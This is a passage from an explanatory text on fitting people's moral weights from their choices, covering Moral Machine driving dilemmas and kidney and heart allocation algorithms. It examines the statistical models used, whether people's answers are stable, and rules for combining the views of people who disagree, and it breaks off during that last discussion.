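| Feature | Weight | Saved by swerving | Saved by staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Children | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | −0.7 | 3 | 0 |
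| Utility | | 3 + 0.5 − 2.1 = 1.4 | 2.0 |

Swerving has a net utility *U* of 1.4 − 2.0 = −0.6. A logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, converts this difference into the probability that the respondent chooses to swerve:

$$P(\text{swerve})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-U}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{0.6}}\approx 0.35$$

The curve allows for inconsistent choices. When two outcomes have the same utility, the respondent picks each one half the time, and when one outcome's utility is higher by 3, the respondent picks it about 95% of the time. If the three pedestrians had been crossing legally, swerving would have had a utility of 3.5, and the probability of the respondent choosing it would have been about 0.82.

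With these weights, the respondent counts a child as 1.5 adults, so two children count as much as three adults. A child crossing on red counts as 1 + 0.5 − 0.7 = 0.8, slightly less than an adult crossing legally, so the respondent would save the adult in about 55% of choices between the two.

The unit of utility affects the predictions here, although it is arbitrary when an agent simply picks the action with the highest expected utility. Doubling all three weights would leave every trade-off the same but lower the probability of swerving from 0.35 to 0.23. The size of the weights therefore also reflects how consistently someone answers. A respondent who clicks carelessly will seem to care less about everything, so it makes little sense to compare one person's raw weight for children with another's.

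### Many weights from few answers

Researchers estimate the weights by searching for values that make the observed answers probable. In the invented case, "stay" has a probability of 0.65 under the weights above, and "swerve" has 0.35. Multiplying the probabilities of all the answers a person gave yields the likelihood of the weights.

A session on the website has only 13 scenarios, while the model has 18 weights. Many different sets of weights would fit one person's answers equally well, and someone whose scenarios included no doctors has provided no direct evidence about how they weigh doctors.

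Kim and colleagues deal with this by estimating individuals and their group together. They treat each person's weights as a random draw from a normal distribution for the group:

$$w_i\sim \text{Normal}(w^g,\Sigma^g)$$

Here $w^g$ is the group's average for each weight. The matrix $\Sigma^g$ records how much people differ on each feature and which weights tend to go together. If people who put a high weight on babies usually also put a high weight on pregnant women, then a respondent's answers about babies help to estimate her weight for pregnancy. Researchers call this a hierarchical Bayesian model: hierarchical because individuals belong to groups, and Bayesian because it starts with assumptions about the likely values and revises them as answers come in. Kim and colleagues estimate everything at once from

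$$P(\mathbf{w},w^g,\Sigma^g\mid \text{answers})\;\propto\; P(\text{answers}\mid\mathbf{w})\,P(\mathbf{w}\mid w^g,\Sigma^g)\,P(w^g)\,P(\Sigma^g)$$

The first factor on the right is the likelihood. The second makes weights far from the group average less probable, and the last two are priors, the researchers' starting assumptions about the group.

As a simplified example, suppose the group's average extra weight for a child is 0.5, with a variance of 0.04 between individuals. Taken alone, one woman's eight answers give an estimate of −0.5, but with so few answers, its error variance is 0.36. The best compromise gives her own answers a share of 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.36) = 0.1 and the group average a share of 0.9, so her estimated weight is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.4. If the variance between individuals were also 0.36, the shares would be equal and her estimated weight would be 0.

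The group's average is a good first guess for most people, so the model needs only a few of their answers. It is a worse guess for people with unusual views. The woman in the example may favour adults, but the model estimates that she favours children until she has answered many more questions.

The idea comes from *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017), which presents a theory of how people learn moral principles by observing others. Its weights apply to abstract concepts such as kinship. $w^g$, which Kim and colleagues call the "group norm", is an average of individual weights that the group may not accept as a rule. A normal distribution has only one peak, so it cannot represent a country split between people who favour the young and people who favour the old.

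### Predicting the next five answers

As an illustration, Kim and colleagues estimated weights for 99 Danish respondents from 1,287 answers. For the main test, they took 10,000 people from anywhere in the world who had completed a session, and drew samples of between 4 and 128 of them. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Three simpler models served as benchmarks:

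| Model | Whose weights? | Weights on |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character weights | One set for everybody | Characters |
| Shared feature weights | One set for everybody | Features |
| Separate individual weights | One set per person, with no group | Features |
| Hierarchical model | One set per person, tied to a group | Features |

The hierarchical model became steadily more accurate as the sample grew. The two shared models also improved, but the model with separate weights for each person did not, because it didn't use one person's answers to estimate anyone else's weights. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's advantage over shared feature weights to its accounting for individual differences, and its advantage over separate weights to its use of information about the group.

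They treated every sample as a single group, regardless of members' countries. The test therefore supports pooling people's answers but does not show that pooling by country is useful. The five answers to be predicted also came from the same session of the same game, so the test does not show whether people would answer the same way on another day.

*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) tested whether the method also works on the choices people made in Faulhaber and colleagues' driving simulator. Using six features, such as old age, infancy and self-preservation, the model predicted 82% of decisions correctly and outperformed both a version without the hierarchy and one with equal weights.

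Accuracy also improved when Sivill weakened the prior assumption that people cluster tightly around the group average. It reached 85.5% when Sivill shifted each person's prior towards their answers to a questionnaire, which included statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others". The gain from the questionnaire varied a lot with how Sivill divided the data, so stated principles may guide some people's choices much more than others'.

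Wiedeman and colleagues tested the assumption of a normal distribution on simulated respondents, whose true weights they knew. When they skewed the distribution, a neural network (a program that learns complicated patterns from examples) predicted decisions better than the hierarchical model. It did so without using individual differences, even though they had given the hierarchical model the population's exact averages and covariances. The hierarchical model still always did better than fitting each person separately, so a somewhat wrong assumption about the group was better than none. Because all the simulated respondents chose by Kim's logistic rule, the simulation could not test whether real people do.

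### Close calls take longer

If the model captures how people weigh outcomes, people should take longer to decide when the model gives two outcomes similar utilities. Kim and colleagues tested this on 22,451 answers from 1,727 Americans, leaving out those that took more than two minutes. They measured certainty as the distance between the predicted probability of swerving and 0.5, so the invented case has a certainty of 0.15, and a choice with a probability of 0.95 has a certainty of 0.45. On average, people answered faster when certainty was higher.

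Kim and colleagues count this as evidence for the model, and the check is useful because they did not fit the weights to response times. But a crowded picture also takes longer to read, and people's choices about it may be harder to predict for other reasons. The pattern also appears outside moral choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Its uncertainty predicted how long people took in a wide range of tasks.

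Response times could also speed up the estimation. Two people who both choose to stay in the invented case give the model the same information, but if one took two seconds and the other forty, the outcomes probably differed more in value for the quicker person. *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles* (Kim, 2018) treats response time as a third source of rapid learning, alongside abstract features and group membership.

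### Finding the missing features

These utility models can use only the features that someone thought to include. With enough data, a neural network can find patterns that nobody listed, but its thousands of parameters are hard to interpret. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used a network to find what a simple model was missing, then added those features to it by hand.

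They analysed about 15 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The simple model had a weight for each of the twenty characters, a penalty for saving a group by swerving, and a penalty for crossing illegally. Unlike Kim's model, it gave every respondent the same weights.

The obvious way to improve such a model is to look at the dilemmas where its predictions are furthest from the data. But some of the largest gaps are flukes. Let *f* be the true tendency of people to choose an option in a given dilemma, *g* the simple model's prediction, and *y* the observed answer, which equals *f* plus random noise with variance σ². Then the average squared error is

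$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-g)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f-g)^2\big]+\sigma^2$$

A better model can reduce only the first term on the right. In one dilemma, a car was heading for four people and could swerve into a dog and three cats. In the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents were recorded as choosing to kill the people, while the simple model predicted 11.5%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people, so the model was probably right and the data wrong.

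A network trained on millions of answers smooths out such flukes, and it predicted 16.8% for the same dilemma. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead of with the raw data. They call this method scientific regret minimisation because it focuses on errors that the researchers could have avoided. It works only if the network's errors are smaller than the noise. Since nobody can observe *f*, they assumed the network was good enough once it predicted better than the simple model did.

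*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), an earlier version of the work, gives examples of the simple model's errors. In one, a car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and can swerve into a cat crossing legally. About 78% of respondents saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference between the values it gave the woman and the cat. In another, the car is heading for a boy crossing illegally and can swerve into an old man crossing legally. Only 35% saved the old man, but the simple model predicted 65%.

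Agrawal and colleagues fixed these errors by adding features for the contrast between the two groups. One applies only when the choice is between people and animals, and another only when it is between old and young people. Four more cover number, gender, fitness and status. In later rounds they singled out pregnant women and doctors, split the age contrast more finely, and combined the contrasts with the signals and the car's position.

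| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Character weights and penalties | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With further contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Share of actual answers in each dilemma | 80.4% |

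No model in the table could come close to 100% accuracy, because respondents disagree. If 60% of people stay on course in some dilemma, a model that makes the same prediction for everyone can be right at most 60% of the time. The bottom row shows the accuracy such a model would reach if it always predicted the choice most respondents made in each dilemma. This figure partly reflects chance patterns in the data, so it probably overstates what is achievable.

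The new features raised average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, but the simple model had failed badly in particular cases. A designer who accepted its 75.6% accuracy would have built a car that killed the pregnant woman to save the cat, against the wishes of more than three quarters of respondents.

The six contrasts match the six features that the Moral Machine's designers used to build their scenarios. Respondents did not know this, but they may have noticed when a scenario was about people and animals, and answered accordingly. The people-versus-animals feature may therefore partly reflect how people respond to an obvious test. It would not apply on a real street where a pedestrian was walking a dog.

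### Checking the findings on new people

Some patterns found by searching a large dataset will be accidental, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of theirs in new experiments. They registered their predictions beforehand and recruited 2,086 people online.

Criminals were an exception to the preference for people over animals. When a car was heading for someone crossing legally and could hit a dog instead, 65% of participants saved a criminal and 88% saved a homeless man. The difference appeared in all 18 comparisons with homeless, old and adult men.

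When there was no crossing signal, participants also gave women and athletes more benefit of the doubt than men and large people. If a car was heading for a woman or an athlete, they treated that person roughly halfway between someone crossing legally and someone crossing illegally. They treated a man weighed against a woman, or a large person weighed against an athlete, almost as badly without a signal as when crossing illegally. All eight statistical tests came out as predicted.

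The evidence that people excuse children who cross illegally is less clear. In the Moral Machine data, when the car was heading for a boy crossing illegally, 64% saved him over an old man, but only 52% did when each had an adult alongside. Agrawal and colleagues suggest this is because the adult should have known better. They report that three of the four differences they expected in the new experiment were statistically significant. But their supplement lists 64% for the boy alone and 71% for the boy with an adult, and the other three comparisons go in the same direction. Unless the columns are mislabelled, the experiment found the opposite of the original effect.

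Binz and colleagues have since used the same method with Centaur instead of the purpose-built network. Centaur also predicted people's choices in a moral decision-making experiment that was not in its training data, so researchers may not always need millions of answers to the dilemma they are studying.

### What a fitted weight means

A character's fitted weight does not by itself show how much respondents value that character's life, because other features can account for part of the preference. In Agrawal and colleagues' final model, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, but most of the preference for people is in a separate feature for people versus animals, which has a weight of 1.034. Leaving aside the car's position, the character weights alone would give the man a 50% chance of being saved over the dog, and adding that feature raises it to 74%.

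Agrawal and colleagues also fitted an alternative model to the same data, using a statistical procedure to select its features. The table compares some character weights from the two models, rescaled so that a man counts as 1.

| Character | Final model | Automatically selected features |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 1 | 1 |
| Girl | 1.37 | 1.87 |
| Old man | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Dog | 0.98 | 0.22 |

The two models predict almost equally well, with 76.8% and 75.8% of answers correct. But a designer who took only the character weights would get very different exchange rates between men and dogs from the two models. Even the invented respondent's weights depend on how the model labels characters. It could count adults at 1 and children at 1.5, instead of counting people at 1 and adding 0.5 for children. Every prediction would be the same, but the weight for "child" would be 1.5 instead of 0.5.

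Leaving out features can also distort the weights. Someone may save children because they have more years left to live, or because their parents would suffer. The Moral Machine shows neither, so the weight for youth includes both reasons. In a set of more varied dilemmas, ranging from coma patients to bear attacks, Sivill found that accuracy rose with the number of features up to seven and then fell. With eleven, the estimation failed altogether.

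Sivill also objects that a weighted sum assumes that people decide in a utilitarian way. Its form is utilitarian, since enough small considerations can always outweigh a large one, but the weights are often far from utilitarian. Agrawal and colleagues call their model of character weights "Utilitarian", though it can value a homeless person less than an executive. The machine Jeremy, by contrast, counted everyone's pleasure equally. In Agrawal and colleagues' earlier version, a model that weighted all characters equally, including animals, predicted only 57.1% of choices.

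These weights reflect observers' choices and don't measure the welfare of the people affected. The −0.7 for crossing on red describes how an observer treats a pedestrian who breaks the law, but that pedestrian loses as much by dying as one who crosses legally. The final model even gives criminals a negative character weight, −0.093, although being hit by a car harms them too.

The logistic function also describes how respondents choose, not how a machine should choose. A respondent who swerves with probability 0.35 is inconsistent or uncertain, which is no reason to build a car that swerves at random 35% of the time. A designer could have the car always choose the outcome with the higher utility, but the data do not settle that decision. Kim and colleagues likewise leave open how to combine many people's weights into one choice.

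Showing people their own weights is one way to catch misreadings. In an experiment in *From Weights to Words* (2026), a program fitted a preference model to each participant's choices and described its three strongest inferences in ordinary language. Participants could affirm or remove each one. A Moral Machine respondent might discover that she had repeatedly saved executives over homeless people, and ask to remove the weight on status. Her past choices would still be evidence of the moral weight she gave to status, but her correction would be closer to a policy preference.

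## Organ allocation: using estimated weights and testing them

Algorithms already help decide who receives a donated kidney in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands. Researchers can therefore put weights estimated from people's choices into a working procedure and see which patients benefit.

A person who needs a kidney often has a friend or relative who is willing to give one but is medically incompatible. A kidney exchange pools such pairs and looks for swaps, in which each donor gives a kidney to the other donor's patient. Loops of three or four pairs also work, but surgeons must perform all the operations in a loop at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Some exchanges run chains, which start with a donor who asks for nothing in return. Each pair can join only one loop, so the exchange must choose between overlapping loops.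 Most exchanges give every possible transplant a numerical weight and look for the set of transplants with the highest total. In the United States, a committee sets these weights.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) tried to get the numbers from the public instead.

### From a survey to a kidney

Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people, recruited online, to name four characteristics of patients that a policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Age had the most support, with 80 answers in favour and 10 against. Next came health that people can partly control, such as drinking and diet (53 to 5), and health problems unrelated to the kidneys (44 to 9). Having dependants was a distant fourth (18 to 5), so the researchers kept the top three. The instructions had mentioned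 age as an example, which probably raised its count. The counts also depend on what came to mind, so more people might have accepted other characteristics, such as a criminal record, if asked about them directly.

A second survey gave each characteristic two possible values, which made eight possible patients. Another 289 people saw all 28 pairs of these patients and chose which patient in each pair should get a single kidney.

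To turn these answers into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each patient *i* a score $p_i$ and predicts that a respondent will choose *i* over *j* with probability

$$P(i>j)=\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}$$

This is the logistic model from the Moral Machine studies in another form, where a patient's score is *e* raised to the power of the patient's utility.

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Share of choices won | Score |
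|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | Healthy | 94% | 1 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
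| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

The top score is about four times the second, so the model predicts that 81% of respondents would choose the first patient over the second. The ratio reflects how many respondents would choose the first patient, not how much more important they think it is to save that patient. If everyone thought past skin cancer was a trivial reason but enough to break a tie, they would all choose the first patient, and the ratio would be enormous.

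A second version of the model calculates each patient's score from the three characteristics. Being 70 multiplies the score by about 0.09, heavy drinking by 0.13 and skin cancer by 0.29. The published table seems to print these scores in the wrong rows, because the multiplication works only if the scores follow the patients' original numbering. With the scores in that order, both versions rank the eight patients the same way.

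The scores only break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest number of patients, *Q*, who can receive a kidney. It then solves the problem again, looking for the highest total score among solutions that still help *Q* patients:

$$\max \sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{v\in c}p_v\Big)x_c \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{c}|c|\,x_c\ge Q$$

Here *c* runs over the possible loops, $|c|$ is the number of patients in a loop, $p_v$ is the score of patient *v*, and $x_c$ is 1 if the exchange uses the loop and 0 otherwise. Under another constraint, each pair can be in at most one loop.

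Suppose one pair could swap with either of two others. One of the competing patients is 30 with skin cancer in remission, the other is 70 and healthy, and both drink rarely. Either swap leads to two transplants, so the exchange uses the scores to choose, and the younger patient is picked because 0.236 is higher than the older patient's 0.070. But the exchange always chooses a loop of three pairs over a loop of two, even if the patients in the larger loop have the lowest scores. Respondents had never compared two patients with three, so Freedman and colleagues had no basis for using the scores to make that choice.

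They tested the algorithm in 20 simulations of five years each, in which half of all matches fell through before surgery, as many do in practice. About 61.7% of pairs found a match whether or not the algorithm used the scores. Each type of patient had about the same chance of a match without the scores, but when the algorithm used them, it matched the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring one.

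Almost all of this difference was among pairs that are hard to match, either because the patient has type O blood and needs a type O donor or because the donor has type AB blood and can give only to type AB patients. Pairs with easier blood types did well under either algorithm. Respondents' opinions about drinking therefore most affected the patients who were already hard to match because of blood type.

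Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 at the top to 0.993 at the bottom. The results hardly changed, because they depended almost entirely on the order of the patients. This is reassuring for anyone who doubts that a survey can measure weights precisely, but it also means that a narrow majority for one type of patient over another can affect who gets a kidney about as much as a near-unanimous one.

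They do not recommend using these scores in a real exchange. Age would need more than two values, the people making the judgements should hear from experts on matters such as the outlook after skin cancer, and patients, donors and surgeons should take part. The procedure also combines two different quantities. The first survey measured policy preferences by asking what a policy should consider, while the second measured the moral weights that people apply to individual patients. Neither survey measured how much each patient would gain from a kidney.

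### Drawing the weights at random

A single set of scores always ranks the light drinker above an otherwise identical heavy drinker, although some respondents chose the heavy drinker. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) uses the same answers to estimate how the weights vary across the population. The method comes from economists' models of consumer demand. It treats each person's weights as a draw from a normal distribution, as Kim and colleagues' model of the Moral Machine does.

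Whenever a pair joins the exchange, the program draws a new set of weights from this distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive that donor's kidney. Because the weights vary, heavy drinkers now sometimes rank first. The variation represents the range of views in the survey, not the donor's own opinions.

To judge the results, Freedman ranked the eight types of patient by each drawn set of weights and recorded the kidney recipient's rank. The average rank was better than with a single set of scores or with equal treatment, and the exchange matched as many people. But the algorithm maximised scores from those same draws, which gave it a large advantage on this measure. A patient might also reasonably object that her chance of a kidney depends on whose opinions the program happened to draw that day.

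### The same question, ten times

These methods assume that a respondent has stable weights to estimate. If she would answer differently next week, a survey taken today reflects her mood as well as her values. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* by asking people about the same pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks.

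Each session had 60 questions, with six repeated pairs scattered among them. Boerstler and colleagues shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats hard to spot. They ran two studies and analysed only people who had answered at least half of the questions. This left 19 of 30 recruits in the first study and 52 of 82 in the second. The table shows two of the repeated pairs from the second study.

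| | Clear pair: A | Clear pair: B | Close pair: A | Close pair: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 20 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work possible afterwards | 30 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Body weight | Normal | Overweight | Underweight | Obese |
| Share of choices | 99.2% | 0.8% | 52.9% | 47.1% |

Stability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated pair that matched their more frequent choice, so it ranges from 50% to 100%. In the second study, average stability was at least 99% for all three uncontroversial pairs, but only 86% to 88% for the three controversial ones. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to every repeated pair. The measure slightly overstates consistency, because someone who tossed a coin for 20 repeats would score about 59% on average. In the first study,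 stability was 90% for the only pair that truly divided people.

Accidental clicks are an unlikely cause. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice in a separate window, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues tested three other explanations.

The data did not fit the idea that people changed their answers out of carelessness. If people change their answers because they rush, their slower answers should be more stable, but average stability was 93.1% for all repeated questions and 92.1% for those that took at least nine seconds. On the close pair in the table, people also took longer when they departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than when they kept to it (9.1 seconds).

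The number of differences between the patients did not explain much either. Both pairs in the table differ in all five features, but people's answers were far more stable for the clear pair.

The best-supported explanation is that people waver when a choice is close. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights, used them to calculate the gap between the two patients' total scores, and compared this gap with the stability of the person's answers on the controversial pairs. The rank correlation was 0.54. Some of this correlation may be circular, because the repeated pairs made up a fifth of the questions used to estimate the weights, and changing answers to a pair pull its two estimated scores together. Still, the explanation also fits the longer response times.

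In the logistic model, people with fixed weights can still choose inconsistently when a decision is close, so such inconsistency does not prove that they lack fixed weights. Someone with an 86% chance of choosing patient A will choose patient B about one time in seven without changing her values.

Changing weights would be a more serious problem, and Boerstler and colleagues think they found evidence of this too. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of different people. Models of a simulated respondent who always followed one strict rule agreed on 88.6%.

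Both comparisons have weaknesses. The models of different people used all of their sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so would disagree more by chance. The simulated respondent was perfectly consistent, even on close calls, so a real person with fixed weights and some inconsistency would also score lower. The experiment shows that a one-off answer to a hard question is unreliable, but not whether the person's weights changed or her choices were noisy.

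### What people say they are doing

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans, who imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for kidney allocation. Participants chose between the two patients in each of three pairs and were asked to explain their choices. One pair was a version of the close pair above, and 12 participants chose patient A.

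A weighted sum gives each extra dependant the same value, and each extra year of waiting the same value, but half of the participants didn't weigh these factors that way. Three considered only whether a patient had any dependants, because they thought losing a parent was terrible whether it happened to one child or two. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because they had heard that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

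Some features mattered only in combination with others. Two people gave weight to a patient's children only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. Another gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were similar in other ways.

Other participants took the factors in order of priority. One compared years of life first, and looked at dependants only if the years were similar. Participants also considered fairness and patients' past conduct, which are not simply benefits to add up.

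A designer can fix some of these failures and still use weighted sums. Adding a feature for "has any dependants" captures the yes-or-no rule, and adding one for "young patient with dependants" captures the combination. Agrawal and colleagues similarly added contrasts to their model of the Moral Machine.

A list with a threshold is harder to capture. Suppose someone chooses the patient who would gain more years of life, unless the gap is under six years, in which case she chooses the one with more dependants. Consider three invented patients:

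| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier | 20 | 0 |
| Yusuf | 15 | 1 |
| Zoe | 10 | 2 |

She chooses Yusuf over Xavier and Zoe over Yusuf because those gaps are only five years, but she chooses Xavier over Zoe because that gap is ten. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, since Zoe's score would have to be higher than Yusuf's, Yusuf's higher than Xavier's, and Xavier's higher than Zoe's. A designer who wants one consistent ranking must overrule at least one of her choices.

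Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours shouldn't matter, then found himself using them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgements, and some wanted more information about the patients. Keswani and colleagues see this as learning, and argue that surveys don't capture it when they record only the final choice.

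The interviews also partly support weighted sums. A few participants handled hard cases by giving each patient points. When the interviewers described five possible strategies, many participants said that adding up weighted features was closest to their own, though they could say only which features mattered more, not by how much. People's accounts of their reasoning may not match what they do. With 20 people and three choices each, the study can show that these ways of reasoning exist, but not how often they would change who gets a kidney.

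### Ways to repair the method

One defence is that some wavering is harmless. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims may pick either one and still have a consistent underlying strategy. Boerstler and colleagues accept this but point out that the patients are not indifferent. They suggest modelling indecision explicitly, so that the system can detect when a respondent has no clear preference. It could then use a lottery or consult someone else, instead of treating a nearly random choice as a judgement. They did not test whether this improves the resulting decisions.

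Another option is to repeat questions and keep only the stable answers. Boerstler and colleagues recommend repeating questions when the stakes are high, but think a single session may be enough when one option is clearly better. However, this filtering tends to remove close calls, which are the most informative. We learn little about someone's weights from her preference for a patient with 20 more years to live over one with 5. We learn much more from the point at which she switches, which is where her answers are least stable. Filtering by response time would be simpler, but discarding quick answers did not leave a more stable set.

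Keswani and colleagues favour asking people for their reasons, supplementing surveys with short interviews, and using models that combine rules with weights. Their interviews show that people can give reasons, but they did not build such a model. Sivill's earlier questionnaire about principles slightly improved predictions of choices in a driving simulator, which modestly supports the idea. A 2026 study of heart transplants tests it more directly.

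### Asking about results

US officials are reviewing how the country allocates donated hearts. They have already adopted a system for lungs that adds up weighted features of each patient, such as medical urgency and distance from the donor. To help set such weights, they ask people which of two features matters more, all else being equal.

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that this confuses means with ends. They want people to say what the whole system should achieve and a computer to work out which patients to choose.

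Their respondents compared two sets of yearly results, A and B, and could choose either one or "too close to call". In one example, B gave recipients 0.7 more years of life per donated heart than A and led to 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list, but 55 fewer people from disadvantaged communities received a transplant.

The method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of six results, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Each answer rules out some sets of weights. Suppose two options differ only in that B is 0.3 higher than A on life years and 0.1 lower on transplants for disadvantaged patients, with every result scaled from 0 to 1. If a respondent chooses B, then

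$$0.3\,w_{\text{life}}-0.1\,w_{\text{disadvantaged}}\ge 0$$

so her weight on life years must be at least a third of her weight on disadvantaged patients. The program discards every set of weights that breaks this condition and asks a question that cuts through the middle of what remains. After up to 30 questions, it switches to a slower method that sorts small samples from a list of millions of candidates and deletes those that the answers rule out. This second stage limits the number of questions that the program should need on average, provided that the answers are consistent.

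Zilberstein and colleagues sent the survey to members of academic communities, and 26 people finished it. They needed 40 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. The results exclude people who gave up, on average after about eight questions. The consultation therefore tested the method but provides little evidence of what patients, surgeons or the public want.

Each person then answered ten more randomly chosen questions. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80% excluding the 12 answers of "too close to call". People chose that option for fewer than 5% of the extra questions, so allowing it removed only a small part of the error. Accuracy rose to 91.2% when Zilberstein and colleagues also counted wrong predictions as correct if the two options' utilities were within 0.1 of each other, but this ignores errors on many of the close decisions that make prediction hard.

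Thirteen respondents had also explained their choices in writing. Language models given these explanations and the earlier answers predicted at most 79.2% of the extra answers, while the weighted sum predicted 82.3%. The difference is about four answers out of 130, which doesn't show that weighted sums are better, but the written reasons gave no visible advantage here. They may still help in other ways, such as by showing that someone misunderstood a question.

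The program then averaged the 26 sets of weights, so the highest-scoring policy maximises the sum of the respondents' utilities. Zilberstein and colleagues trained a neural network to allocate hearts in line with the averaged weights, using records from January to March 2019, and tested it on the rest of that year. The table compares the network with the current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life.

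| Result | Average weight | Current policy | Most life years | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| Survival for a year on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
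| Miles travelled per donor | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Share of the best achievable score | | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The best achievable score in the last row comes from a planner that knows in advance which hearts and patients will arrive. The optimised policy and the simple rule both come close to it, and the simple rule does so without using anyone's weights. The survey's main effect in this simulation was to trade about a tenth of a year of life per donor for more transplants among disadvantaged and hard-to-match patients.

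The comparison with current policy depends even less on the survey. The optimised policy does better on everything except distance, so anyone who cares little about distance would prefer it, whatever their other weights. The results are simulated and based on predicted life years, so doctors would need to check the predictions before relying on such a large gain.

Each weight also depends on the range chosen for its attribute. The weights of 0.37 for life years and 0.04 for miles each apply to a move from the bottom of the range to the top. Widening the range for miles would raise its weight even if people's preferences stayed the same. The averages also hide disagreement between respondents. The mean weight for hard-to-match patients was 0.10, but the standard deviation was 0.16, so some respondents cared about these patients far more than others did.

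### Patients or policies?

The kidney interviews support part of the case for asking about results. Many participants wanted to consider age because they expected younger patients to live longer, but doctors can predict this better than survey respondents can. Respondents who compare total life years don't have to guess what age or past skin cancer implies for survival. They can also weigh numbers of people against other goals, which Freedman and colleagues' respondents could not do.

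But people also care about how a policy gets its results. Five of Keswani and colleagues' participants worried about age discrimination. A respondent who gives a high weight to life years may never realise that a computer could increase them by passing over older patients, and her answers do not show whether she would accept that. Questions about average results also cannot show whether she would give priority to the worst-off patient, because averages hide how gains and losses are distributed among individuals.

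The two kinds of question could be combined. A survey like the first kidney survey could establish which patient features a policy may use, and questions about results could then set the trade-offs within those limits. Zilberstein and colleagues' study did not include that first step.

Unstable answers are a problem for both kinds of question. The heart survey asked each person to choose between policies in a single sitting. A question that splits the remaining weights down the middle is, by design, close to a tie on the program's best current estimate, and kidney respondents wavered most on close choices. If someone answers an early question differently from how she would next week, the program may discard the weights that describe her best. In simulations with noisy answers, the method had about 30% less error than another method that needed a similar number of questions. No one has yet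 tested whether real respondents would arrive at the same weights a week later.

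## Combining the values of people who disagree

Even if everyone gave stable answers, a designer would need a rule for combining the values of people who want different things. Suppose a machine can choose between three options, and the table shows how well off each of the three people affected would be under each option.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
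| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 19 | 81 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 | 144 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 125 | 5 |

The sum picks A and maximin picks C. B has the highest Nash product, which multiplies everyone's welfare together:

$$W(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}U_i(x)$$

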